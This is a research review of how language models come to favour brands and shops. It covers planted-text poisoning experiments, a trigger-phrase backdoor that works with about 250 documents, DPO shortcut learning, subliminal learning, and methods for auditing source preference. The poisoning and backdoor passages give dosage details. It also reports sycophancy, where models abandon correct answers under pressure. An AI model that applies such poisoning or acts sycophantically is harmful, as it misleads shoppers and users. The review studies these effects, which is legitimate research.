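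The small effects that remain in the larger models are uncertain, partly because the test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs. After fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 2.3 points at the lowest dose, 3.3 at the middle dose and 2.6 at the highest. A real effect would normally grow when the dose rises a hundredfold, so much of the shift may be noise.

A change in question format may also have contributed to the drop. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues asked each question in the same format as the planted text. Afterwards, they used the fine-tuned model's chat format. Some of the planted preference may have remained in the model but been tied to the original format. Shoppers would use the chat format, though, so the lower figures are the ones that matter in practice.

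Zhang and colleagues still found a bias in a 7-billion-parameter model after both fine-tuning and preference training, so it is too early to conclude that planted preferences disappear in large models. A larger dose does not explain why their result differs from that of Graf and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues planted about a million tokens for each pair, compared with 52 million in the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained at 0.1%. The teams' different fine-tuning data seems a more likely explanation, but nobody has applied both procedures to the same model.

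The results before fine-tuning also suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so larger models got more planted text at the same percentage. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens at 0.01% of its corpus and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on 284,000 at a tenth of that share, 0.001%, and shifted by 11.1 points. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which could make up for the smaller share.

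### Why 250 documents would not make a brand the favourite

A better-known result also suggests that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant backdoors that would make models produce gibberish only when the input contained a particular trigger phrase. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 100 documents did not work, but planting 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

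The trigger-phrase result doesn't imply that 250 web pages praising a moisturizer could make every chatbot recommend it. A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so all the text that contains it teaches the model the same thing. Moisturizers appear in a huge number of articles, reviews and rival advertisements, which associate them with many other brands.

Clean text also affects a planted preference differently depending on whether the preference is tied to a trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied this in fine-tuning by mixing examples that had both a harmful trait and a trigger with clean examples that had neither. The clean examples removed the trait from answers to ordinary prompts but not from answers to prompts with the trigger, because they helped the model learn when the trait applied. A general brand preference has no trigger to separate it from the clean text,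 so clean text should weaken it everywhere.

The number 250 is also misleading because the documents were long, averaging 1,680 tokens each and 420,000 in total. A comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens. The smallest dose Graf and colleagues used, equivalent to roughly 500 such comments, shifted the smallest model by 3 points before fine-tuning. A dose of about 520,000 tokens, more than the total for the 250 documents, shifted their largest model by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 afterwards. That is a modest change in the odds between two named brands, whereas the backdoor reliably turned the model's output into gibberish.

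Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 with their estimate for comments, and calculate that someone would have to try to place comments on 100,000 to a million web pages to reach 250. The calculation applies at most to backdoors, and only if a short comment has as much effect as a long document.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened this effect. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

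Planted text could improve what a model says about a moisturizer without making the model more likely to suggest it. Both preference experiments had the model choose between two named rivals, but a shopper usually names only a type of product and lets the model choose the brands. The startup study that Martinez describes showed that a model can recognize a product and still rarely suggest it.

The comparison with a backdoor is closer for a new brand with little other text about it. A few hundred promotional pages could make up most of the training text about the brand, much as the trigger documents make up all of the training text about the trigger. That might be enough to determine how the model describes the brand when asked about it by name, but no experiment has tested this.

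### Planted comparisons and ordinary marketing copy

Planted text is an unusually direct way to teach a preference, because its questions look just like the test questions and its answers state that one brand is better than the other. A real product page is more likely to describe a cream's ingredients and texture without mentioning any rival. To learn a preference from such a page, the model would have to generalize from a description to a comparison, which is probably harder with the same amount of text.

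The planted dialogues also promoted only Citroen, whereas a real corpus contains marketing from both Citroen and Renault, along with reviews and complaints from drivers. If similar amounts of marketing cancel out, the advantage might go to the company that publishes the most, or to neither. The experiments on inserted text found that one seller's gain shrinks when its rivals copy the method, but no one has run the equivalent experiment on a training corpus.

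These differences suggest that a given amount of marketing copy has less effect than the same amount of planted text. But there is far more marketing copy, since 2.23% of lines in FineWeb are promotional or spam, more than twenty times the highest share in the planting experiments. That figure covers all sellers and many kinds of spam, so any single brand's share is much smaller. Still, a company with thousands of product pages and many retailers repeating its descriptions could exceed the smallest planted amounts without trying to influence a model.

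No published study appears to have compared the recommendations of a model trained on a full corpus with those of one trained on the same corpus without ordinary marketing copy, or to have tested the effect of adding such copy. The closest studies measured other outcomes. Henriksson and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with and without low-quality lines, including promotional ones. The models trained on the filtered text did better on a test of commonsense reasoning, but the researchers did not ask them about brands. The filtering also removed several other kinds of text, such as legal notices and formatting errors, so even a change in brand preferences would have been hard to attribute to the marketing.

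Wettig and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of topics and page formats, but they too tested only general knowledge and reasoning. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) built models that label documents for 18 properties, including commercial bias. They released labels for more than three billion documents and say that text dominated by marketing "may degrade model objectivity". They did not test that claim, but their labels would make it much easier to run the missing experiment, which would compare models trained with and without marketing text. A fair comparison would replace the removed marketing with other text about the same kinds of products, because otherwise the model trained without marketing might know less about those products.

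### Brand counts in open corpora

Another approach is to count how often a brand appears in a corpus and check whether models trained on that corpus recommend it more. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) predicts this relationship and lists frequency in the pretraining text as one of three influences on which brands a model includes, alongside retrieval and later tuning. Testing the prediction requires a model with a public training corpus, which rules out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

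Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) ran the nearest test in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, works of art and products appeared in Olmo 3's 7.4 trillion tokens of training text. They then repeatedly asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular, and ranked the names by the answers. For the larger model, the rank correlation with the counts was 0.78 for organizations and 0.72 for products, where 1 would mean an identical order.

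Part of that correlation comes from the choice of names. For each type, the sample included the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent of 5,000 names, and it is easy to tell a famous product from one that almost nobody mentions. Among the 200 most frequent products, the correlation was only 0.43. That figure is more relevant to recommendations, since shoppers usually choose among brands people have heard of.

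Mozafari and colleagues conclude that how often something appears in training data mainly determines how popular a model rates it. Their correlations cannot establish this, because things that are actually more popular also tend to appear more often. For products, the correlation between the number of appearances and views of the matching Wikipedia pages was 0.69. Popularity also differs from quality, so a model could correctly rate one moisturizer as more popular and still recommend another.

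In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and on example comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country that had appeared more often. This tendency became much weaker when the researchers sampled the web text so that all countries appeared about equally often, which is evidence that the difference in frequency helped cause it.

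The models' preference for the more frequently mentioned country faded as they learned the right answers, but late in training they were still more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequently mentioned one. If the training text contained too few example comparisons, the models never learned the task and mostly chose based on which country came first or last in the question. Chan and colleagues found the same sequence of strategies in larger open models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some strategies did not appear in every task or model size.

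The questions were about countries and people rather than brands, and they had correct answers. "Which moisturizer is best?" often has no correct answer, so a model cannot overcome the shortcut by learning it. Frequency might therefore have more influence on recommendations, or the order of the options might determine them, as it did for the small models that never learned the task. The strong effects of list order in the ranking experiments make the second possibility plausible too.

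No published study appears to link brand counts in an open corpus directly to the brands that a model recommends, but two other studies come close. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) compared four shopping categories and found that models generally predicted users' preferences better where product names were more frequent in an open corpus. However, four categories are very few, and prediction accuracy doesn't show which brands a model recommends. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found that pretrained models already associate certain brands with the wording of advice, but did not count how often those brands appear in the corpus.

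Even a link between how often a brand appears in training data and how often a model recommends it would not show that marketing was the cause. A brand's name appears in its own product pages, independent reviews, news reports and customers' complaints, and a simple count of mentions does not distinguish among them. Researchers would have to separate the mentions by author, which is difficult because a review may paraphrase the seller's text.

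## Whether preference training forms brand preferences without brand text

In October 2026, Parikh found that the brand a model names most readily is often not the one it recommends. The two should match if the amount of text about a brand decided what a model recommends. Models name Nike when asked simply to name a running shoe brand, but they pick Brooks when asked to recommend brands and choose one. Parikh's explanation is that pretraining supplies the candidates, and later training on which of two answers is better selects among them. If that is right, marketing text in the corpus could make a brand a candidate without making the model recommend it.

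### Naming a brand and picking one

Parikh asked 102 models four questions about each of 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. In three of the questions, the model had to name, choose or recommend a brand and reply with only the name. In the fourth, a short conversation, the model first made a recommendation, usually a list of about four brands, and then had to say which one it would pick.

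| What the model had to do | Categories, out of 42, where the most common answer differs from the most commonly named brand | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 | 57% |
| Recommend brands and then pick one | 26 | 31% |

The models largely switched to the same new brands, from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines, and from Google to DuckDuckGo. This pattern appeared in models from every major developer.

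The models seem to have moved away from the most obvious brand, often to one with a good reputation among enthusiasts. Parikh describes their picks as mostly niche and specialist, which fits Brooks, Sierra Nevada beer and Stumptown coffee but not Apple laptops, Sony cameras or Hyundai electric cars.

The conversation format also contributed. When Parikh asked in a single step which brand the model would pick, the most common answer changed in only 15 categories. A model may be more likely to pass over the first item when it has to pick from a list it has just written.

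### The stage at which the pick changes

To find out at which stage of training the change happens, Parikh used three open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. Their developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage.

To make the test work even on a model fresh from pretraining, Parikh gave each checkpoint a list of three brands, including the one that the 102 models usually name and the one they usually pick. Parikh then started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that each brand came next. The score is the probability of the picked brand over the named one, averaged over both list orders and the 26 categories where those two brands differ.

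| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during DPO | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points | 7 to 25 |

The pretrained models already leaned slightly towards the picked brand. Tulu's base model completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10 of 20. DPO then strengthened the lean in all three models, and reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, barely changed it. In the two OLMo models, part of DPO's effect reversed a drop during supervised fine-tuning. Measured from the end of pretraining, the gains are about 18 points for OLMo 3 7B, 15 for Tulu and 10 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

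The picked brand was the base model's second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories, which suggests that DPO did not simply amplify each model's second choice. Across all 42 categories, DPO tended to raise brands that the base model was less likely to recommend, although the correlations are weak (−0.14 to −0.23).

The largest of the three changes, in OLMo 3 7B, is also the least certain, because it barely appeared in the model's generated answers. Parikh had the models generate picks from lists written after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3 7B chose the picked brand in 34% of cases before DPO, 36% after it and 42% after reinforcement learning, whereas the probabilities for the same lists rose from 37% to 51% at DPO. Shoppers see generated answers rather than probabilities, so DPO had little practical effect on that model. In Tulu and the larger OLMo, generated picks changed by 11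 and 15 points at DPO.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, gives another reason for caution about attributing a trait to one training stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on three other measures of sycophancy, and DPO raised the scores by only 2 to 4 points, even though one of the measures also involved challenging correct answers. Since two studies of sycophancy in the same model can differ this much, one set of brand tests cannot settle where brand preferences form.

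### Preference data with almost no brands

The preference data contain few examples that could explain the change at DPO, such as an answer recommending Brooks marked as better than one recommending Nike. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories and noted the first brand in each answer. The picked brand came first in three of the better answers and one of the worse ones. The supervised fine-tuning examples contained more brand recommendations, but these favoured the market leader by 43 to 8.

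This search would miss indirect associations, such as praise for Firefox in an answer about programming. But the same change also occurs in categories unrelated to brands. The probability that OLMo 3 7B chose pesto as a sauce was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The sauce question comes from an earlier study, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which showed that models converge strongly on such answers. When asked to pick any word, 105 models said "serendipity" 46% of the time.

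A model can acquire a trait from preference data that contain no clear examples of it. Blank and colleagues found no overt sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference pairs, so they looked at which models had written the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, the answer labeled better came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the other from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge comparing the two. This method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which showed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two weak models' answers.

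In Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B. When they trained OLMo only on pairs of answers from these two models, with the larger model's answers labeled as better, it abandoned correct answers 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. They repeated the training with other pairs of models, and the ratio between the two models' sycophancy explained about three-quarters of the variation in the result. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method rated as most responsible for the sycophancy made little difference, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

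*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a case in which a model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers can become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Hu and colleagues also selected subsets of a real preference dataset that made models sycophantic when trained on them, including models other than the one used for the selection. Ordinary training does not involve such deliberate selection, and neither team tested brands. But their results make it plausible that a preference for Brooks could form without any text about shoes.

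### Judge models as a possible source

Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judge which answers are better. In Tulu's training, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness (*Tulu 3*, 2024). If GPT-4o gave higher ratings to answers with less obvious suggestions, Tulu could have learned to make such suggestions from questions on other subjects and later done the same for shoes.

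To test this, Parikh looked at the categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the Tulu base model's favourite. DPO moved Tulu's pick 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was the cause. Models from different developers tend to pick the same brands, so the move may only reflect the general shift already measured. A better test would check whether Tulu moved further towards GPT-4o's picks than towards those of models that did not rate the answers. Parikh also had to use the current GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that rated the answers.

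The same test on the OLMo models, with Qwen3 32B as the teacher, found changes of −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. However, the results of Blank and colleagues suggest this test may have measured the wrong thing. Their student models learned from the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. For brands, the equivalent would be a brand that Qwen3 32B favours more than Qwen3 0.6B does, which is not necessarily Qwen3 32B's favourite. No published study appears to have tested that.

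If judges do pass on their preferences, they may have acquired those preferences in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models, which developers train to score answers. It found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma had systematically different values, even when trained on the same preference data, and traced the differences to the underlying pretrained models. If a judge like GPT-4o also keeps preferences from pretraining, marketing text in its pretraining corpus could influence the models that learn from its ratings. Promotional text could therefore be the original source of a brand preference even when the preference data mentions no brands.

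The findings about training stages also have limited reach. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. The 102-model survey shows that the switch from one brand to another is widespread, but not that DPO causes it in other models. The questions were also very short and contained nothing about the buyer, and in the audit by Monaco and colleagues, even a three-sentence profile changed the recommendations.

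### How correct labels can teach a shortcut

Preference training can also create a bias more directly, when names do appear in the data. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with online shops. They studied source preference, which means favouring one website's items over another's that meet the request equally well.

Researchers used DPO to train three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose between two products. The products were real, but they replaced the shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. In each of 5,000 training pairs, one product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements, such as a price limit, than the other, and the label always marked that product as the better choice. The training sets differed only in how often the better product came from Kelto. The researchers then tested the models on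 pairs in which both products met the same requirements.

A second experiment used Amazon's name in place of Kelto's, with eBay, Etsy or AliExpress as the other shop. The table gives the range of results across models and, for Amazon, across the three other shops.

| Training pairs in which the shop had the better product | Invented shop chosen between equal products | Amazon chosen between equal products |
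|---|---|---|
| No DPO | about 50% | 53.7% to 62.7% |
| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% | 17.7% to 25.3% |
| 50% | 49.4% to 51.0% | 49.7% to 51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% | 78.0% to 82.5% |

An unfamiliar shop became a clear favourite even though every label was correct. This is possible because of what DPO rewards. For each pair, it tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β[r(better) − r(worse)])

where r is the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since DPO began, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, whatever the model used to tell them apart.

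Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single feature predicts the label:

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p(better) − p(worse)|

Here p(better) and p(worse) are the shares of better and worse answers that have the feature. If Kelto's name is on 80% of the better products and 20% of the worse ones, the accuracy is 0.8, so a model that always chose Kelto would be right on 4,000 of the 5,000 pairs. Checking each product against the request would work on all of them, but it is harder, and the shop's name is a useful hint when that check is inconclusive. Every training pair had a better product, so the model never learned that the name should not matter when the products are equal. With balanced data, the accuracy is 0.5 and the name does not help the model choose the better product.

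Curci and colleagues developed the formula for pairs like OLMo 3's, in which one model writes all the better answers and another writes all the worse ones. Any feature that distinguishes the two models' answers can become a shortcut. For example, OLMo 3's developers noticed that the larger model's answers were also longer. Using a wider range of models to write the answers helps, but it does not remove a shortcut if the feature is actually correlated with quality.

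That exception may apply to shops. Among the shopping sites that appeared most often in their searches, Song and colleagues found that models choosing between equally suitable products tended to prefer sites whose products met requests better on average (a correlation of 0.78). If Amazon's listings fit requests more often, even a fair judge would produce training data that favors Amazon. The correlation does not show that this happened, because nobody knows what the models' original training data contained.

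The balanced training brought the preference for Amazon back to about 50%, but it requires labels that show which product is better and control over which shop appears with the better product. The reversed training made the models avoid Amazon, which shows that the correction can go too far. Song and colleagues tested only two-product choices like those in the training data, so it is unclear whether the correction would hold in an open conversation.

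This shortcut can't explain the move from Nike to Brooks, because it depends on names that rarely appear in OLMo 3's preference data. But a different feature could work the same way. If the better answers in preference data usually contain more specific or less predictable suggestions, a model could learn to avoid obvious ones. That would explain both Brooks and pesto, but it's a guess until someone measures this feature in the data.

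### Popular in lists, less often the single pick

Monaco and colleagues found that chatbots favour brands that many people search for. Parikh's results seem to contradict this, largely because the two studies counted different things. Monaco and colleagues counted a brand if it appeared anywhere in an answer, while Parikh's main result concerns the one brand that the model finally picked.

In Parikh's data, the brand that a model usually names appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was its final pick in only 31% of cases. When that brand was on the list, it came first 60% of the time, but the model picked it only 37% of the time. A random draw from the list would have picked it 30% of the time. Market leaders therefore have a large advantage in getting onto the list but very little in the final choice.

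The studies also differ in the brands they compare. Monaco and colleagues included more than a thousand brands, many of them obscure. Brooks is less famous than Nike but far better known than most makers of running shoes, so a model can favour well-known brands in general and still recommend Brooks over Nike. *Incumbent Advantage* compared real brands with invented ones, so its results don't show whether a model would recommend Nike over Brooks.

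Malthouse and colleagues similarly found that brands that always appear on a list do not necessarily rank first. Five brands of cordless drill appeared in every list that their six models produced, but DeWalt consistently ranked highest, while Bosch and Ryobi ranked lower. For drills and hiking jackets, the models favoured premium brands such as Milwaukee and Patagonia over mass-market ones such as Black+Decker and Eddie Bauer. This fits Parikh's finding that recommendations do not depend on fame alone, but the pattern did not hold in all five of their categories.

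Web search could still change a model's final pick. Parikh excluded Perplexity's Sonar because it always searches, and only spot-checked one other model, Claude Opus 5.5, with search available. Claude did not search in any of the 42 categories, and it moved away from the usual named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did. GPT-5.5 searched in nearly every call in the audit by Monaco and colleagues, so its picks might depend more on the pages it retrieves.

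The measure that matters to a seller depends on how people use the model. A shopper who reads a list of four brands can still buy the Nikes, but an AI agent making the purchase has to choose one brand.

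## How to tell a bias from a sound judgement of quality

An AI agent shopping for running shoes may pick Brooks over Nike, or buy from Amazon when eBay has an equally suitable pair. Either choice could reflect a bias or a sound judgement, depending partly on what counts as a fair recommendation.

One standard is that a model should rank pages with equal content equally. If two moisturizer pages list the same ingredients, price and rating, a model that prefers one for its name gives the shopper no visible benefit and makes it harder for a new company to compete. Song and colleagues apply this standard in their study of source preference. They warn that such preferences can narrow shoppers' choices and could grow stronger if developers train later models on earlier models' selections.

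The other standard treats reputation as evidence. Sellers have little reason to volunteer bad news, so a product page rarely mentions how often the product breaks or how the shop handles refunds. Buyers learn these things over years, and a brand's reputation can reflect what they have learned. Reputation matters most for experience goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge before using them. *Incumbent Advantage* counts skincare among these, because similar products have nearly identical active ingredients and the results vary from person to person. A model that ignored reputation would treat a cream with decades of satisfied users the same as one that appeared last week with a copied description.

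The two standards are compatible if a model gives a name only the weight justified by what it predicts about facts missing from the page. Suppose two shops sell similar $40 kettles, buyers return 4% of one shop's kettles and 12% of the other's, and a return costs the buyer about $10 in time and postage. The lower return rate is worth about 0.08 × $10, or $0.80, per kettle. A model gives sound advice if it chooses the more reliable shop at equal prices, but it gives the name too much weight if it still chooses that shop when its kettle costs $8 more.

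It is easier to measure how much weight a model gives a name than to determine how much weight the name deserves. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for a source sometimes completely overrode the content, but takes no position on whether such preferences are desirable.

### Counting recommendations over many runs

The most basic test is to ask a model the same question many times and count the brands it names. Malthouse and colleagues define brand recommendation probability as the share of answers in which a brand appears among the first k names. They also calculate a brand's mean reciprocal rank by scoring each answer 1 if it lists the brand first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, and 0 if the brand is absent, then averaging the scores. If a brand comes first in 10 of 40 answers, third in another 10 and is missing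 from the rest, its recommendation probability for k = 3 is 50% and its mean reciprocal rank is (10 × 1 + 10 × ⅓) ÷ 40, or 0.33.

These figures show what shoppers are likely to see, but they cannot show bias, because the drill a model recommends most often may also be the best one. They are still a necessary starting point, since a single answer does not reliably show what the model usually recommends.

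The company SparkToro had 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the chance of ChatGPT or Google's AI producing the same list of brands twice was less than one in 100. This measure is strict because two long lists that differ by one brand count as different. How often a brand appeared varied less than its position in the list.

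Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, used a measure that gives credit for partial agreement:

overlap = brands recommended in both answers ÷ brands recommended in either answer

GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended brands of business software, professional services and consumer products, with web search turned on. The last column of the table gives the overlap as the number of brands that two lists of ten would share.

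| Answers compared | Overlap | Brands shared by two lists of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same model | 0.50 to 0.61 | about 7 |
| Same question, one model from each company | 0.33 | about 5 |
| Reworded question, same model | 0.29 | 4 or 5 |
| Question with an added requirement, same model | 0.14 | about 2 |

In tests, rewording a query, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), altered the recommendations about as much as switching from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's. Making the models reason for longer did not help.

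Adding that a company has fewer than 50 employees should change the answer, because a small company may well need different software from a large one. The low overlap in the last row is therefore not a fault in itself. The figure for rewording is more worrying, but the researchers used 50 questions for the repeats and about 20 for the rewordings, so the difference in questions could explain some of the gap between the two figures.

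In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode the same Swiss consumer questions. The average overlap in brands between answers to the same question within 24 hours ranged from 0.33 for sporting goods to 0.48 for consumer electronics. Some questions had an overlap above 0.8 and others below 0.2. The cited sources changed about as much within a day as from one day to the next, which suggests that changes to the web explain little of the instability.

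### How many runs an audit needs

If a brand appears in about half of a model's answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points after 20 runs and 17 after 30, according to Jack and colleagues. An audit of that size could not reliably detect a brand's rise from 50% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 runs by the usual approximation (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²).

The right number also depends on what the audit compares. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends running a small pilot and then calculating

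runs per question = 4 × R ÷ V

where R is the variance among repeated answers to one question and V is the variance between questions. The 4 comes from requiring that real differences between questions account for 80% of the variance in their averages. With n runs, that share is V ÷ (V + R/n), which equals 0.8 when n = 4R/V.

One or two runs were enough to tell 250 very different questions apart by the number of brands named in an answer. For five versions of one question about gifts, the pilot data were too noisy to determine how many runs were needed. In simulations of a single model with two versions of a prompt, five runs of each version had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference. An 80% chance required 15 to 25 runs.

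Żatuchin earlier recommended fixed numbers of runs but withdrew the recommendation because the numbers came from synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that uses the method in a commercial product. The formula is standard statistics, but the estimates from the pilot data need independent confirmation.

Repeating one question does not show how the model would answer if the question were worded differently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that, in tests of language models generally, averaging repeated answers reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions.

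Suppose a brand's true recommendation rate varies between wordings of a question with a standard deviation of 20 points, and individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 50 points. An audit that uses one wording 400 times has a standard error of √(20² + 50²/400), or about 20 points. An audit that uses 40 wordings ten times each has a standard error of √(20²/40 + 50²/400), or about 4 points. Both audits use 400 answers, so spreading them over many wordings is clearly better for learning what shoppers in general will see.

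### Changing only the name

A name swap is stronger evidence than an audit because it can show that the name itself affects the recommendation. For example, Monaco and colleagues found that a page ranked higher with its real names than with invented ones.

If a model recommends a product less often when its well-known brand name is swapped for an unknown one, the model is using the name, but it isn't necessarily wrong to do so. A careful buyer who relies on reputation would also hesitate over an unknown brand. A more informative test would use two real brands with known failure rates and check whether the model prefers the more reliable one. It would also have to check the size of the preference, since a model can favour the more reliable brand too strongly.

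### Comparing equally suitable products

Name swaps use pages that a researcher has altered. To find out whether the same preferences affect choices among real search results, researchers have to compare items that differ in many ways. Song and colleagues did this with 12 models and 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. Acting as an agent, each model wrote a search query, received up to ten results and selected the ones worth showing to the user. It could not open the pages and saw only a title, a short extract and the web address for each result.

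The comparison has four steps:

1. Another language model judges which of the user's requirements, such as a colour or price limit, each result meets. It sees the title and extract without the web address or any website names.
2. The researchers pair results from different websites that meet exactly the same requirements.
3. They show the agent the list repeatedly, rotating it until every item has occupied every position. A list of eight takes eight runs.
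4. For each position, they compare the run that puts the first item there with the run that puts the second item there. If the agent selects only one of the two, that item wins. If it selects both or neither, they tie.

The rotation matters because list order strongly affects rankings. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 85% to 89% of individual requirements, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

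A website's raw share of wins would depend on which competitors it happened to face. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from the results of pairwise contests. It gives each website a rating β, and the average website has a rating of 0. The preference score against an average website is

τ = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2))

where ν is a constant that sets how common ties are. The three terms below the division sign are the relative chances of a win, a loss and a tie. With β = 0.4 and ν = 1, the score is

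(1.49 − 1) ÷ (1.49 + 1 + 1.22) ≈ 0.13

The agent would therefore select that website's items about 13 percentage points more often than an average website's items that meet the same requirements.

Every model preferred some websites and avoided others. Across the four most common websites for each type of request, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and website showed a statistically significant preference for or against the website. The median score was +15 points for preferred websites and −18 for avoided ones. All 12 models preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two significantly preferred Target. Ten models preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

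This is much better evidence of a preference than an audit can provide, because neither list position nor the user's stated requirements can explain it. But the options are matched only on what the title and extract show about those requirements. Even if Booking.com has better cancellation terms than Expedia, for example, the comparison would treat their rooms as equal.

Avoiding some websites may also be sound judgement. Among the 20 websites that appeared most often in product searches, the six that most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. A Pinterest post may match the requested colour and size, but an agent can reasonably prefer a page where the user can buy the product, even though the list of requirements did not include being able to buy it there.

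### When the better match loses

The strongest of these tests gives the agent a reason to choose against its preference. Song and colleagues paired items so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They looked at comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one item. The table shows the median results across models and types of request. Neutral websites are those for which they found no significant preference.

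| Website with the less suitable item | Website with the more suitable item | Less suitable item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

In product searches alone, the figure in the first row ranged from 54% to 97% across the 12 models. The agents could see the same titles and extracts as the judging model, so they often passed over an item that better matched the user's request. Mistakes by the judging model would make the difference between the rows less clear but could hardly create such a large gap.

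These results are hard to defend under the equal-content standard, but some could still be sound under the reputation standard, because a buyer may care less about getting the preferred colour than about whether the shop delivers at all.

Models' avoidance of some websites also seems to matter more than their preference for others. When one of the two items came from a neutral website, most models chose the worse item more often if the better one came from an avoided website than if the worse one came from a preferred website. Since many avoided websites are not shops, part of the 68% may come from agents sensibly declining to send shoppers to sites such as Facebook. Counting pairs of actual shops separately would show how large that part is. The researchers also used the same runs to classify the websites, so an item with an unusually appealing extract could raise both its website's rating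 and the 68%.

In *Incumbent Advantage*, by contrast, a known brand with clearly worse specifications almost always lost. Its entries always gave the price, rating and number of reviews, whereas extracts from search results often leave these out. This suggests that brand names matter more when the model has less information about the products.

### Hiding and swapping the web address

Matched items can still differ in ways the list of requirements doesn't cover. To isolate the effect of the website's name, Song and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same lists with web addresses and website names hidden. Restoring this information raised the scores of preferred websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered the scores of avoided ones by 5.9. In nine of the models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change.

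The changes are much smaller than the median scores of +15 and −18. Those medians cover only the most common websites, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, much of the preference probably comes from the items themselves or from clues to the website left in the text.

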